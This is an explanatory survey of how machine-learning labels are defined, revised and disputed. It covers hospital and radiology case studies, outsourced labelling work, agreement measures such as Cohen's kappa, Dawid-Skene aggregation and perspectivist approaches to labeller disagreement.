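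A model trained on reverts cannot distinguish vandals from well-meaning beginners, as patrollers asked when they first talked to the ORES team. It gives both a single kind of score, so patrollers must work out which is which. It may also repeat past unfairness to anonymous editors. The Foundation's staff set the 15% rule for every wiki, although a community with three active editors can review far fewer false alarms than one with three hundred. The project's stated measure of success is whether people who use the new patrolling dashboard patrol more, which they could do even if the filter often showed them the wrong edits.

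Revert risk is therefore a sensible first filter for a wiki that has no labels of its own, as long as people check the flagged edits. It is a poor reason to give up locally made labels, and a risky basis for reverting edits automatically, as PatruBOT's mistakes with a damage score suggest. A community can also combine the two approaches by training on reverts and collecting a much smaller set of labels for testing. The Foundation's researchers did something like this for Wikidata, a database edited by volunteers. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, the test file for the Wikidata revert-risk model contains labels from expert annotators, alongside predictions from both the new model and ORES. Anyone with the file can compare the two models against the experts' judgements, and not only against reverts.

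## How do hospitals, companies and outsourced labelling teams settle what a label means?

On Wikipedia, the editors who asked for a damage classifier also labelled edits, used the scores and could complain about them in public. Elsewhere, these jobs are often split among people who know different things. In a hospital project, doctors know what they want a program to recognise, and engineers know what a camera can pick up. A company that buys labels may send its instructions to workers in another country who never learn what the labels are for. Researchers have observed both kinds of project and recorded who decided what the labels meant.

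### How an intensive-care codebook shrank

*Constructing a Classification Scheme* (Valentine, Bohn and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-year study of medical and AI researchers who were developing a computer vision system for intensive care units. The team had to write a codebook, which tells labellers what each category means and when to use it. They originally aimed to classify complex clinical activities, based on clinical needs, but the codebook gradually narrowed to physical objects and simpler activities.

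Valentine and colleagues trace the change to four kinds of decision: what data the team could collect, which activities anyone could detect in it, which categories to offer, and what rules to use for assigning them. Other hospital projects show how each of these decisions can remove something doctors wanted.

The mobility study *Leveraging Computer Vision in the Intensive Care Unit (ICU) for Examining Visitation* (2024) used depth images, in which each pixel records a distance from the camera. Such an image can show that someone is sitting up, but not what is on a monitor's screen. Labellers drew a box around each person and chose one of four postures: lying in bed, sitting on a bed, sitting on a chair or standing. A physiotherapist would also want to know how much effort it took the patient to stand, but labellers couldn't determine this from a single image, whatever their instructions.

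For *Continuous Patient Monitoring with AI* (2024), a professional team marked people, beds and chairs in more than 40,000 images and labelled each person's role as "patient", "staff" or "other". A program could use these labels to work out that a patient is alone. Someone else has to make the clinical judgement of whether being alone is dangerous for that patient, because the categories don't cover it.

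A labelling rule can narrow a category without changing its name. *AI-Assisted Competency Assessment from Egocentric Video in Simulation-Based Nursing Education* (2026) describes a codebook with sixteen clinical actions. Two of them, listening to the lungs and listening to the heartbeat at the lower tip of the heart, look much alike on video. Labellers choose "lung sounds" if the stethoscope is on the back or moves between several places on the chest, and "apical pulse" if it stays at the tip of the heart for at least 15 seconds. If the position is unclear, they choose "lung sounds" and flag the clip for review.

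Labellers can apply this rule without guessing what the nurse had in mind, and the codebook forbids such guesses. But if a student listened to the heart for five seconds and moved on, the check would not meet the definition of "apical pulse", even though an examiner might think it the most important moment in the video.

Experts sometimes ask for narrower categories themselves. *SocialMirror* (2026) concerns the behaviour of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The educators who worked with these adults advised the researchers to label only what they could see and avoid psychological interpretations that nobody could verify. The narrower codebook was probably the more honest choice, since a stranger watching a video may see that a man has turned away but can't tell whether he is bored or upset.

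Valentine and colleagues mainly argue that labellers can only use the categories they are given. Checking labellers for carelessness or prejudice will therefore not reveal a missing category. Their study covers one project, and nobody ran a second version with the original codebook. That version might not have worked at all. Recognising objects is also useful in itself, but, as with other proxies, people may start to treat "a person is standing by the bed" as if it meant "the patient is receiving care".

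Teams also differ in when they settle their categories. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller, Wolf and colleagues (2021) studied labelling teams that included subject experts and found three patterns: principled, iterative and improvisational design. In the ordinary sense of these words, a principled team starts from an existing theory or standard, an iterative team revises its categories in rounds, and an improvising team works them out as examples arrive. *SocialMirror* is a clear example of iteration, because its codebook came from watching videos, talking to the educators and revising the categories. Starting from a standard is quicker only if the experts share one.

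### Labels that hold a conclusion but not the reasons

Radiologists often don't share a standard. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent eleven months in the radiology department of a large American hospital while its managers, themselves radiologists, considered which AI tools to adopt. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings, conducted 22 interviews and followed five tools through a full evaluation.

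All five tools had impressive published results. The mammogram tool, for example, had an AUC of 0.93, 0.11 higher than the radiologists'. Yet all five disappointed the managers when the hospital tried them. One manager, looking at the software's outline of a brain tumour, said, "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it."

To find an explanation, the managers began comparing how experts had produced the labels with how radiologists work. Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as the difference between "know-what" and "know-how". A label records a conclusion, such as "malignant". To reach that conclusion, a radiologist may compare older images, consider the patient's history and ask a colleague. The breast ultrasound tool received only two cropped images.

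The managers also learned that the experts who read cases for the mammogram tool had seen only the current image. The developers had withheld earlier images to give people and software the same information. In ordinary practice, radiologists consider it malpractice not to look at earlier images. The restriction allows a fair comparison on a single image, but it is a poor test of whether the software is better than a radiologist at work. Because biopsies supplied the labels for the tool's published score, the restriction may have harmed the labels less than the radiologists' results, which would exaggerate the tool's lead.

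Some of the disagreement came from competing standards. To estimate a child's bone age, a radiologist matches an X-ray of the hand to pictures in an atlas, and different hospitals use different atlases. A tool could reproduce its developers' labels perfectly and still give different estimates from a hospital that used another atlas. When the managers put one of their own tumour outlines on the screen, they found they would have drawn its regions very differently.

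The hospital's trials had weak labels of their own, as a comparison with the developers' labels shows.

| Tool | Labels behind the published results | Labels in the hospital's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | Drawn by one of four experts, then approved by a neuroradiologist | Drawn by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
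| Chest X-ray triage | Diagnoses from four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Mammogram | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |
| Breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |

For both breast tools, the developers had the better labels. If the software found a cancer that the hospital's radiologist had missed, the trial would usually have counted that as the software's error. One manager objected that it takes at least a year to learn whether a negative result was wrong. The trials are good evidence that the tools disagreed with this hospital's radiologists, but weak evidence about who was right in the case of the breast tools.

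Factors other than the labels could also explain the disappointing results. For example, the tumour tool's developers had used research images of much higher quality than those in everyday practice. Spencer (2022) objects more generally that explanations based on finished tools miss what people learn while developing them, a limitation that also applies to Lebovitz and colleagues' study.

The hospital continued with the tumour, bone age and chest tools, and made no decision on the two breast tools. The chest tool puts urgent X-rays at the front of the queue, and radiologists still read every image, so the managers could tolerate some errors. The managers also changed one of its labels so that an enlarged heart counted as "normal", which altered how many patients moved up the queue. In this queue "abnormal" had come to mean "read this one sooner", and the people who ran the queue were entitled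 to decide which conditions deserved that, even though a cardiologist would hardly call an enlarged heart normal.

In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, a later article for managers, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise them to look past the performance reports and find out what ground truth the developers used. A buyer can ask about this before a trial.

### Why definitions change during labelling

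An expert's way of working is easier to see during labelling. For *Capturing Requirements for a Data Annotation Tool for Intensive Care* (2025), Wac, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues watched seven intensive-care doctors in Bristol label printed records of the same five patients. The doctors had to mark the periods when each patient was "weaning" from a mechanical ventilator. Published definitions of weaning conflict, so the researchers supplied one: reducing the ventilator's support with the aim of eventually removing the breathing tube. They did not tell the doctors how to mark the page.

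Some doctors looked for the start of weaning and worked forwards, while others looked for the removal of the tube and worked backwards. Several wrote their reasons beside the label, such as a change in the ventilator's mode. After marking a period, they often reread the record and sometimes changed the mark. Wac and colleagues conclude that labelling software should make such revisions easy and record the labeller's name, reasons and confidence. Those notes would preserve a little of the know-how missing from the radiology labels.

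The study was a single 45-minute session with one observer, and six of the seven participants were junior doctors. Its purpose was to specify software, so it describes how the doctors worked but does not measure how closely their labels matched. The records also showed the doctors what happened later, which is information a bedside classifier would not have. Weaning, as defined here, depends on an aim. A doctor who sees that the tube came out on Tuesday will readily interpret Monday's reduction as weaning, but on Monday the same reduction might have been a brief experiment. Wac and colleagues mention this sort of hindsight as a possible source of bias.

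The Bristol doctors revised individual labels. People also revise the category itself, and may not notice. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) named this "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. A person labelling web pages as "about travel" or "not about travel" begins with a rough idea of travel, which becomes more definite as they decide how to label a page about commuting, then one about luggage. By the five-hundredth page, the labeller may be applying a rule that would have changed some of the first fifty labels.

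In an experiment reported in the slides *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, nine machine learning experts each labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert gave the same label both times to 81.7% of the pages, so about 37 of the 200 labels changed. Careless slips would move roughly as many pages into a category as out of it. For six of the nine experts, a statistical test showed that the changes ran more in one direction than the other, which suggests that their idea of the category had shifted. This may have happened while they were labelling, as they refined the idea, or over the four weeks, as they forgot where they had drawn the line.

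*Machine Teaching* (2017) lists concept evolution among the problems that ordinary machine learning research neglects because it usually takes the labels as given. The order in which messages are labelled can affect the damage. Suppose labellers go through all the clinic messages in the first week and all the shop messages in the second, and become stricter about "urgent" as they go. The classifier will then learn that messages from clinics are more often urgent, although only the labellers' standard changed.

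Kulesza and colleagues address this by letting people postpone a decision. With their "structured labelling", someone who is unsure about the commuting page can put it in a named group with similar pages and decide about them all later. If the decision changes, so does the label of every page in the group. In their experiments, people labelled more consistently with this method than with ordinary labelling. Amershi (2016), one of the researchers, adds that participants preferred it, and attributes the gain to the groups making people's decisions visible and easier to remember. The named groups also give the requester a short list of the questions that the definition leaves open.

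### A codebook entry before and after revision

Suppose the support manager and the engineer from the earlier example write this entry in their codebook: "Mark a message *urgent* if delay would cause harm to people, stock or sales." Two labellers each work through 500 messages. The engineer then shows them both a new message from a clinic: "Our vaccine fridge has failed. We have borrowed another, but it has to go back tomorrow at noon." One labeller marks it "not urgent" because the vaccines are safe today, and the other marks it "urgent" because they will spoil if nobody helps.

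Both labellers have followed the entry, which doesn't say how long a delay it refers to. The engineer can't work this out from the message, and a vote among labellers would decide this label but leave the rule unclear. So the engineer asks the manager what happens to a message after the classifier sorts it. Urgent messages go to a technician on call, and all others get an answer by the end of the next working day.

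That supplies the missing part of the definition, which now reads: "Mark a message *urgent* if harm to people, stock or sales is likely before the end of the next working day." The clinic's message now counts as urgent, because an ordinary reply on Friday afternoon could come too late. The engineer adds the message to the codebook as an example, and adds a contrasting one in which the borrowed fridge is available for another two weeks.

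The labellers must now redo some of their earlier labels, and which ones depends on how each labeller had read the first entry.

| How the labeller read "delay" | Labels of "urgent" | Labels of "not urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Harm would come today | 100, keep | 400, check again |
| Harm would come sooner or later | 180, check again | 320, keep |

A message that threatens harm today also threatens harm before the end of tomorrow, so the stricter labeller's "urgent" labels are still correct, but their "not urgent" labels may include messages about harm tomorrow. The more lenient labeller's "not urgent" labels are still correct because those messages would never lead to harm, but some of the messages they marked "urgent" may be about harm next month. Of the 1,000 labels, 580 need rechecking.

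If the engineer had not recorded who gave each label, all 1,000 would need checking. If the labellers had also noted their reasons, the number could be much smaller. For example, if the stricter labeller had written "no harm at all" beside 340 of the 400 messages marked "not urgent", only the other 60 could change, and the total to check would fall to 240. The dates of the labels matter too, because either labeller may have changed their reading of "delay" partway through.

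The test messages need the same treatment. Otherwise the engineer would train a classifier on the label's new meaning but mark its answers wrong whenever they didn't match the old one.

### Categories that come with the contract

In this example the engineer could ask the manager, but workers at a labelling company are usually several steps away from anyone who knows the answer. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang did several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two such companies, one in Buenos Aires with about 200 data workers and one in Sofia with about 60 freelancers. Both recruit people from poor or vulnerable groups, and almost all the workers in Sofia were refugees from the Middle East. The researchers held 24 interviews, including some with managers of labelling companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled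 images.

For one project in Sofia, a Spanish client wanted workers to outline the damage in photographs of cars and grade how bad it was. The client sent step-by-step instructions with example pictures. Ali, who briefed the other workers and answered their questions, did not know what the labels were for. When the workers' outlines differed, Ali called them into the office to make the outlines consistent. The company's founder, Eva, described the aim as "the standardization of everyone's understanding".

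Another project there involved labelling photographs of people for a facial recognition system. The client emailed workers, asking them to give each face a sex, an age group and an ethnicity from a list of seven: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The list had no obvious place for many people from the workers' own region. The age groups also overlapped, so someone aged 16 fitted both "2-16" and "16-65". Yet Ali remembered it as an easy project about which nobody had asked any questions. An engineer therefore can't assume that instructions are clear because workers ask no questions.

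The Buenos Aires company had one project without instructions. A possible client wanted it to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station, and left the categories to the workers. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they watched the video. They wondered whether an ambulance needed its own category. Although the workers were improvising, they did not feel free. Nati, a quality analyst, told the researchers that they were trying to guess what the client would value most.

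At both companies, workers passed questions up the hierarchy and seldom settled them among themselves. In Buenos Aires, a worker asked a reviewer, who asked a team leader, who asked the quality department, which asked the client. Managers defined a good label, in different words, as one that matched what the client expected.

Miceli and colleagues conclude that clients impose their categories on workers and, through them, on the data. Most of the workers did not see it that way and found the labels self-evident. The researchers, drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, interpret this as a sign that the workers had thoroughly accepted the client's categories as natural. That may be right, but it is hard to test, because a complaint would also have counted as evidence of imposition. Many of the workers in Sofia also spoke too little English to explain their views at length. The practical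 findings are more solid. The workers rarely knew what the labels were for, and nobody recorded who had settled which question or why.

For the doctoral dissertation *Whose Truth?*, Miceli (2022) went back to both companies and worked with their employees over a longer period on ways to document their projects. In Miceli's view, workers obeyed because of narrow instructions, restrictive software, insecure jobs and local economic crises. Workers in Buenos Aires had earned $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum. Miceli proposes a shared record of each project in which workers can write down their objections and help to change the instructions. For the face photographs, a worker might have written that none of the seven ethnicities fitted a person, which would have been useful for the client to know.

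There seems to be little comparable fieldwork on the specialists who now label data for AI laboratories. Arzberger and colleagues (2026) argue that developers use people's judgements to align AI with human values but routinely treat those people as interchangeable instruments. But a surgeon hired for expert judgement may have much more power to dispute an instruction than a freelancer in Sofia, so Miceli's findings may not apply to these specialists.

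### When is a client entitled to uniform labels?

A client could reply that it is paying for uniform labels. An insurance company needs every worker to grade the same dent in the same way, and it knows better than they do which dents it pays for. If each worker graded damage by personal conviction, the labels would be useless to the client and no fairer to anyone else. Workers at both companies also told Miceli and colleagues that clear instructions and fewer categories made their work easier. The researchers object to standards that serve only profit, and do not claim that standardisation is harmful in itself.

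The reply is convincing when the client knows what the labels are for, the instructions cover the cases that come up, and someone will answer questions about the rest. Instructions often leave out cases that come up. According to *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), writing complete guidelines is often impractical even for concepts that look simple. When guidelines have gaps, conscientious workers fill them in different ways, and the usual checks for bad work can then reject honest answers. A client who treats every disagreement with the majority as carelessness will get uniform labels but miss the signs that the definition is incomplete.

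Even good written rules need people to keep interpreting them. In *Pixels and Weights*, an ethnography of computer vision laboratories, Engdahl (2025) studied researchers building a shared test dataset of daily activities and found that their standards and protocols depended on less visible work to keep the participants aligned. Ali's meetings in Sofia also kept people aligned, but Ali could only pass on the client's instructions, without knowing their purpose.

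Such work costs money, and Nati expected the client for the petrol station project to refuse to pay for a second person to check each count. Some improvements are cheap, such as adding a paragraph that tells workers what the labels are for. The hospital monitoring project gave its labellers an "exception" tag for cases they were unsure about, and the face project could have done the same. Miceli and colleagues also recommend that clients record whose categories they used and who resolved disagreements.

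A client's authority also depends on what the label describes. The insurer may decide how deep a scratch must be to count as "severe", because the category exists for the insurer's own use. The client of the face project could decide where "old" begins, but not how old anyone in the photographs was. Ethnicity is harder still, because people have their own views about their ethnicity, which a worker cannot learn from a picture. The people in the photographs had no part in the contract, and Eva did not know whether they knew that a company was using their pictures.

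## What should be done when labellers disagree?

Suppose an online forum wants a classifier for offensive comments, and two labellers give the same comment different labels. Many projects would collect a third label and keep the majority answer. That works well if one of the two clicked the wrong button, but badly if the instructions never covered this kind of comment. If both understood the comment and the instructions but disagree about what is offensive, the vote only shows which view most of the three labellers hold.

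### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A labeller reading quickly marks "I would kill for this recipe" as a threat | Ask the same person again, or collect more labels |
| Unclear rule | The instructions don't say whether insults aimed at oneself count | Decide, add the decision to the codebook and relabel the affected comments |
| Ambiguous example | "Nice work, genius" could be praise or sarcasm | Show more of the conversation, or record that the comment is ambiguous |
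| Different views of the construct | Two people understand a joke about a religion in the same way, but only one finds it offensive | Decide whose view the label should record |

A remedy that works for one cause of disagreement can be useless for another. Showing labellers more of the conversation may reveal that "genius" was sarcastic, but it won't settle the disagreement about the joke, because both labellers already understand it.

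The causes of disagreement also overlap. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace disagreement to the data, the task and the labellers, and note that a text can be clear under one set of instructions and ambiguous under another. They cite an earlier study by Sandri and colleagues, which found that differences of opinion were the main cause of disagreement about offensive language.

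Labellers disagree about more than matters of opinion. For *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024), contestants searched a large image collection for labels that a program had probably got wrong, such as "bird" or "muffin". They submitted 10,668 different image-label pairs. Nineteen people judged each pair, and fourteen others judged most of the pairs again. For 38.5% of the pairs, neither "yes" nor "no" reached 66% of the answers. The contestants had looked for difficult cases, so ordinary photographs would cause much less disagreement. But some of the difficulty came from the question, because people can recognise a drawing of a bird and still not know whether the label "bird" is meant to include drawings.

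A project can separate slips from settled views by showing labellers some of the same comments again a few weeks later. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two people with identical views who were each that inconsistent would also disagree with each other about 25% of the time, so a project that finds 25% disagreement between its labellers can't conclude that their views differ.

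### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of examples to which two labellers give the same label. This is misleading when one label is rare, because two people who mark nearly everything "not toxic" will agree on most comments even if they never read them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each labeller assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

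Suppose two labellers, A and B, judge 100 comments.

| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A: not toxic | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 comments, so $p_o$ is 0.90. Each marks 15% of the comments as toxic. By chance, both would choose "toxic" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the comments and "not toxic" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so $p_e$ is the sum, 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. The labellers achieved about 61% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

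The same raw agreement can go with very different values of kappa. In each row below, the ten split comments divide five each way.

| Both say toxic | Both say not toxic | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.745 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

In the last row, the labellers never agree that a comment is toxic, but their raw agreement is still 90%. Kappa reveals this, but it also depends on how common toxic comments are in the sample, so the kappas of two projects are hard to compare.

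A high kappa does not show that labels are valid. Labellers who mark a support message "urgent" only when the customer says it is urgent might reach a kappa close to 1, yet all miss a message from a clinic that reports a broken vaccine fridge without calling it urgent. Labellers can also agree because they share a prejudice or misread a rule in the same way.

A low kappa is also hard to interpret. Xu and Jurgens point out that such measures don't separate the ambiguity of the examples from the unreliability of the labellers. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) cites a kappa of 0.25 for the grading of ovarian cancer slides. Nobody could tell from that figure alone whether the readers were careless, the slides were unclear or the grades were badly defined.

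### What a majority vote hides

If 20% of a large pool of labellers would find a certain comment offensive, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen labellers will do so is

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

A dataset with 1,000 comments like this one would therefore label about 104 of them "offensive" and 896 "not offensive", although people are divided in the same way over all of them. The two sets differ only in who happened to label them. A classifier trained on these labels will learn that such comments are not offensive, and no one could tell from the labels that one person in five disagrees.

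Larger panels make the labels more consistent but obscure the minority's view. With five labellers, the chance of an "offensive" majority falls to 5.8%, and with a hundred it is practically zero. A comment that offends 40% of people then gets the same label as one that offends nobody.

A classifier can look much better than it is when the test leaves out the labels of people who disagree with the majority. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the test included those labels.

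### Estimating each labeller's error rates

A majority vote gives a careless labeller the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate how often each observer errs without knowing the true answers. They had medical records in mind, where several people may note the same fact about a patient differently. Dataset builders now use the method to combine the labels of paid crowds. It works as follows:

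1. Take the majority answer for each comment as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each labeller's answers with the provisional truths. Among comments provisionally counted as toxic, how often did this labeller say "toxic"? How often did the same labeller say "toxic" about the others? Also count how common toxic comments are.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each comment is toxic, given who said what about it.
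4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the provisional truths, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' theorem. If $p_c$ is the share of comments whose true label is $c$, and $\pi^{(j)}_{c,y}$ is the probability that labeller $j$ answers $y$ when the truth is $c$, then

$$P(\text{truth} = c \mid \text{answers}) = \frac{p_c \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{c,\,y_j}}{\sum_k p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,y_j}}$$

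where $y_j$ is labeller $j$'s answer. Suppose the current estimates are that 20% of comments are toxic, that Ana says "toxic" for 90% of toxic comments and 5% of the others, and that Ben and Cem are little better than guessing, at 60% and 40%. Ana marks a new comment "toxic", and Ben and Cem mark it "not toxic". The numerator for "toxic" is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288, and for "not toxic" it is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0144. The comment is therefore toxic with probability 0.0288 / 0.0432, or about 67%, and Ana outweighs the majority.

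*Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) speeds up the Dawid-Skene procedure by choosing the most likely answer for each comment in every round, instead of keeping the probabilities as the original does. It converged up to 7.84 times as fast with similar accuracy.

With few labels, the estimated error rates can be far too extreme. If a labeller has judged only three toxic comments and got them all right, the estimated chance that they miss a toxic comment is zero. A single "not toxic" from them then makes the whole product for "toxic" zero, whatever the other labellers said. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) avoids this by treating each labeller roughly as if they had already judged eight examples of each category and got 60% right. Goh and colleagues add a classifier's prediction to the labellers' answers, partly because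 the Dawid and Skene model works poorly when examples have few labels.

The model also assumes that labellers err independently and that each labeller's error rates are the same for all comments with the same true label. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares the model with majority voting. The model does better when most labellers are spammers who answer without looking, because it can identify the few good ones. It does worse when there are two types of example and some labellers know only one type, because it gives most of the weight to those labellers and then gets the other type wrong.

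The procedure also makes a more basic assumption, that every comment has a true label. Suppose one labeller in five considers jokes about a certain religion offensive. The procedure starts from the majority vote, so it counts that labeller's answers on those jokes as false alarms. It then gives less weight to the same person's "offensive" on every other comment, including threats that the others overlooked. This is right if the labeller was careless, but if the labeller knows more about the religion than the others do, the procedure has given less weight to the best-informed person. Xu and Jurgens describe a newer model, NUTMEG, that estimates a separate answer for each demographic group, so it can distinguish a group's shared view from one person's mistakes.

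### Adjudication

In adjudication, a designated person or panel settles the disputed labels. This costs more than a calculation, but an adjudicator, unlike a calculation, can give a reason for the decision. If the adjudicator decides that insults aimed at oneself don't count and writes this down, labellers can apply the decision to later comments. If the adjudicator only picks a label, labellers will have the same dispute over the next such comment.

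The adjudicator's work is easier if labellers say how they reached their answers. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers record which guideline they applied to each example, since most projects lose this information. If two labellers cite the same guideline but choose different labels, they probably interpreted the example differently. If they cite different guidelines, the codebook may contradict itself.

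An adjudicator's authority depends on the kind of dispute. A senior radiologist may see a fracture that two juniors missed. Nobody has comparable expertise about whether a joke is offensive in general, although a forum's owners can decide whether to allow it on their site. A project that calls the owners' decision the "correct" label should state that "correct" means correct under the forum's policy.

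### One rule or many views

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset builders should choose between two aims before labelling starts. In prescriptive labelling, everyone applies the same written rule, whether or not they agree with it. A company that moderates posts under a published policy needs labels of this kind. In descriptive labelling, people report their own views, as they would in a survey, which is what a researcher studying what people find hateful needs. Röttger and colleagues complain that the labels in most datasets neither follow one rule consistently nor represent any group's range of opinion.

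One experiment compared asking labellers for their own opinion with asking them to apply a definition, using 200 Twitter posts and 60 labellers in three groups of 20. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two labellers, can measure the agreement within each group.

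| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines made a very large difference, but a short definition made none. People who had only the definition apparently relied on their own views, since they disagreed about much the same posts as the first group. People who run a project and give their labellers a one-paragraph definition of "hate speech" may therefore believe they are collecting prescriptive labels when they are actually surveying the opinions of very few people.

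The choice between prescriptive and descriptive labelling also determines what disagreement means. In prescriptive labelling, it shows that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule is incomplete, and either can be fixed. In descriptive labelling, a kappa of 0.20 may accurately reflect a divided public or may result from careless work, and the kappa alone isn't enough to tell which. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) recommends checks that don't depend on agreement, such as mixing in control examples so clear that no attentive person could get them wrong.

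An advantage of prescriptive labels is that anyone can read the rule and object to it. But whoever writes the rule may not consult anyone from the groups it affects. And even the 300 pages of Facebook moderation guidelines that leaked in 2021, which Röttger and colleagues mention, must leave some posts to the labeller's judgement.

### The perspectivist case

Perspectivism is the view that datasets should keep labellers' different answers rather than reduce them to one. Basile and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version. Weak perspectivists consult many people about each example but may still combine the answers into one label, by a vote or a discussion among experts. Strong perspectivists keep all the answers when they train and test the model.

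The main argument against majority voting is that it assumes the majority is right and everyone else is mistaken, and often neither is true. On a difficult example, most labellers may be wrong and outvote the few experts. Other examples legitimately fit several categories. Fleisig and colleagues add that dataset builders confuse bias in the statistical sense, meaning answers far from the average, with prejudice. A labeller who belongs to the group a comment insults may give an unusual answer because they recognise a slur the others don't know, in which case the other labellers may be the prejudiced or ignorant ones.

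Basile and colleagues extend this argument to medicine, partly on the evidence of low kappas, and call full objectivity "a mirage". The argument is weaker here because one of the doctors must be wrong, as with the two radiologists and the tumour. Their disagreement doesn't show that both answers are right, but it is a good reason to record both, because a program trained on only one label can't learn that the case was uncertain. For the joke about religion, there may be no test that could show either labeller to be wrong. The recommendation to keep the individual answers is sound in both cases. Keeping them costs almost nothing once a project has paid for the labels, and anyone can later use them to compute a majority, from which they could not be recovered.

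### Training on the distribution of answers

If one labeller in five finds a comment offensive, a project can train on the distribution itself, 0.2 "offensive" and 0.8 "not offensive", often called a soft label. The usual loss for this is the cross-entropy:

$$\ell = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of labellers who chose label $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives it. The loss is lowest when the two are equal, so the model learns to predict how labellers' answers are split. The simplest way to do this, which needs no special software, is to include the comment in the training set five times, once with each labeller's answer. The average of the five ordinary losses is exactly the formula above.

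When the panel is small, the share of labellers who choose a label is an imprecise estimate of the share in the wider population. If the true share is 20%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points with five labellers and 4 points with 100. Röttger and colleagues note that representing a population's views of a single example takes dozens or even hundreds of people. One study they cite asked 641 people about just 15 examples.

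A distribution of labels also doesn't show who objects. Gordon and colleagues argue that the people who build a classifier usually need to know this. A comment that offends a random fifth of readers and one that offends nearly all the members of a small religion can have the same soft label, and a forum might reasonably treat the two comments differently.

### Predicting each labeller

Other models are trained to predict how each labeller would answer. Some share most of their parameters across all labellers and have a separate output for each. Others represent each labeller by a list of numbers learned from that labeller's past answers, which works better when there are thousands of labellers who have each labelled only a few examples. A model can predict a group's view by combining its predictions for the group's members.

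*Learning With Disagreements* is a series of competitions that test systems designed to learn from labellers' disagreements. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the report on the second edition, left open how best to evaluate a system when people frequently disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The competition used four datasets. In two, hundreds of people had judged sarcasm or irony in short exchanges. In the other two, the same four people had judged 500 pairs of questions for similarity of meaning, or 500 pairs of sentences for whether one follows from the other. Teams could predict the distribution of answers, each labeller's answer, or both.

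These are the errors in predicting individual labellers for the three best systems and two simple baselines. The datasets use different error measures, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Similar questions | Sentence inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
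| Always the most frequent answer | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Random answers | 0.352 | 0.499 | 0.367 | 0.497 |

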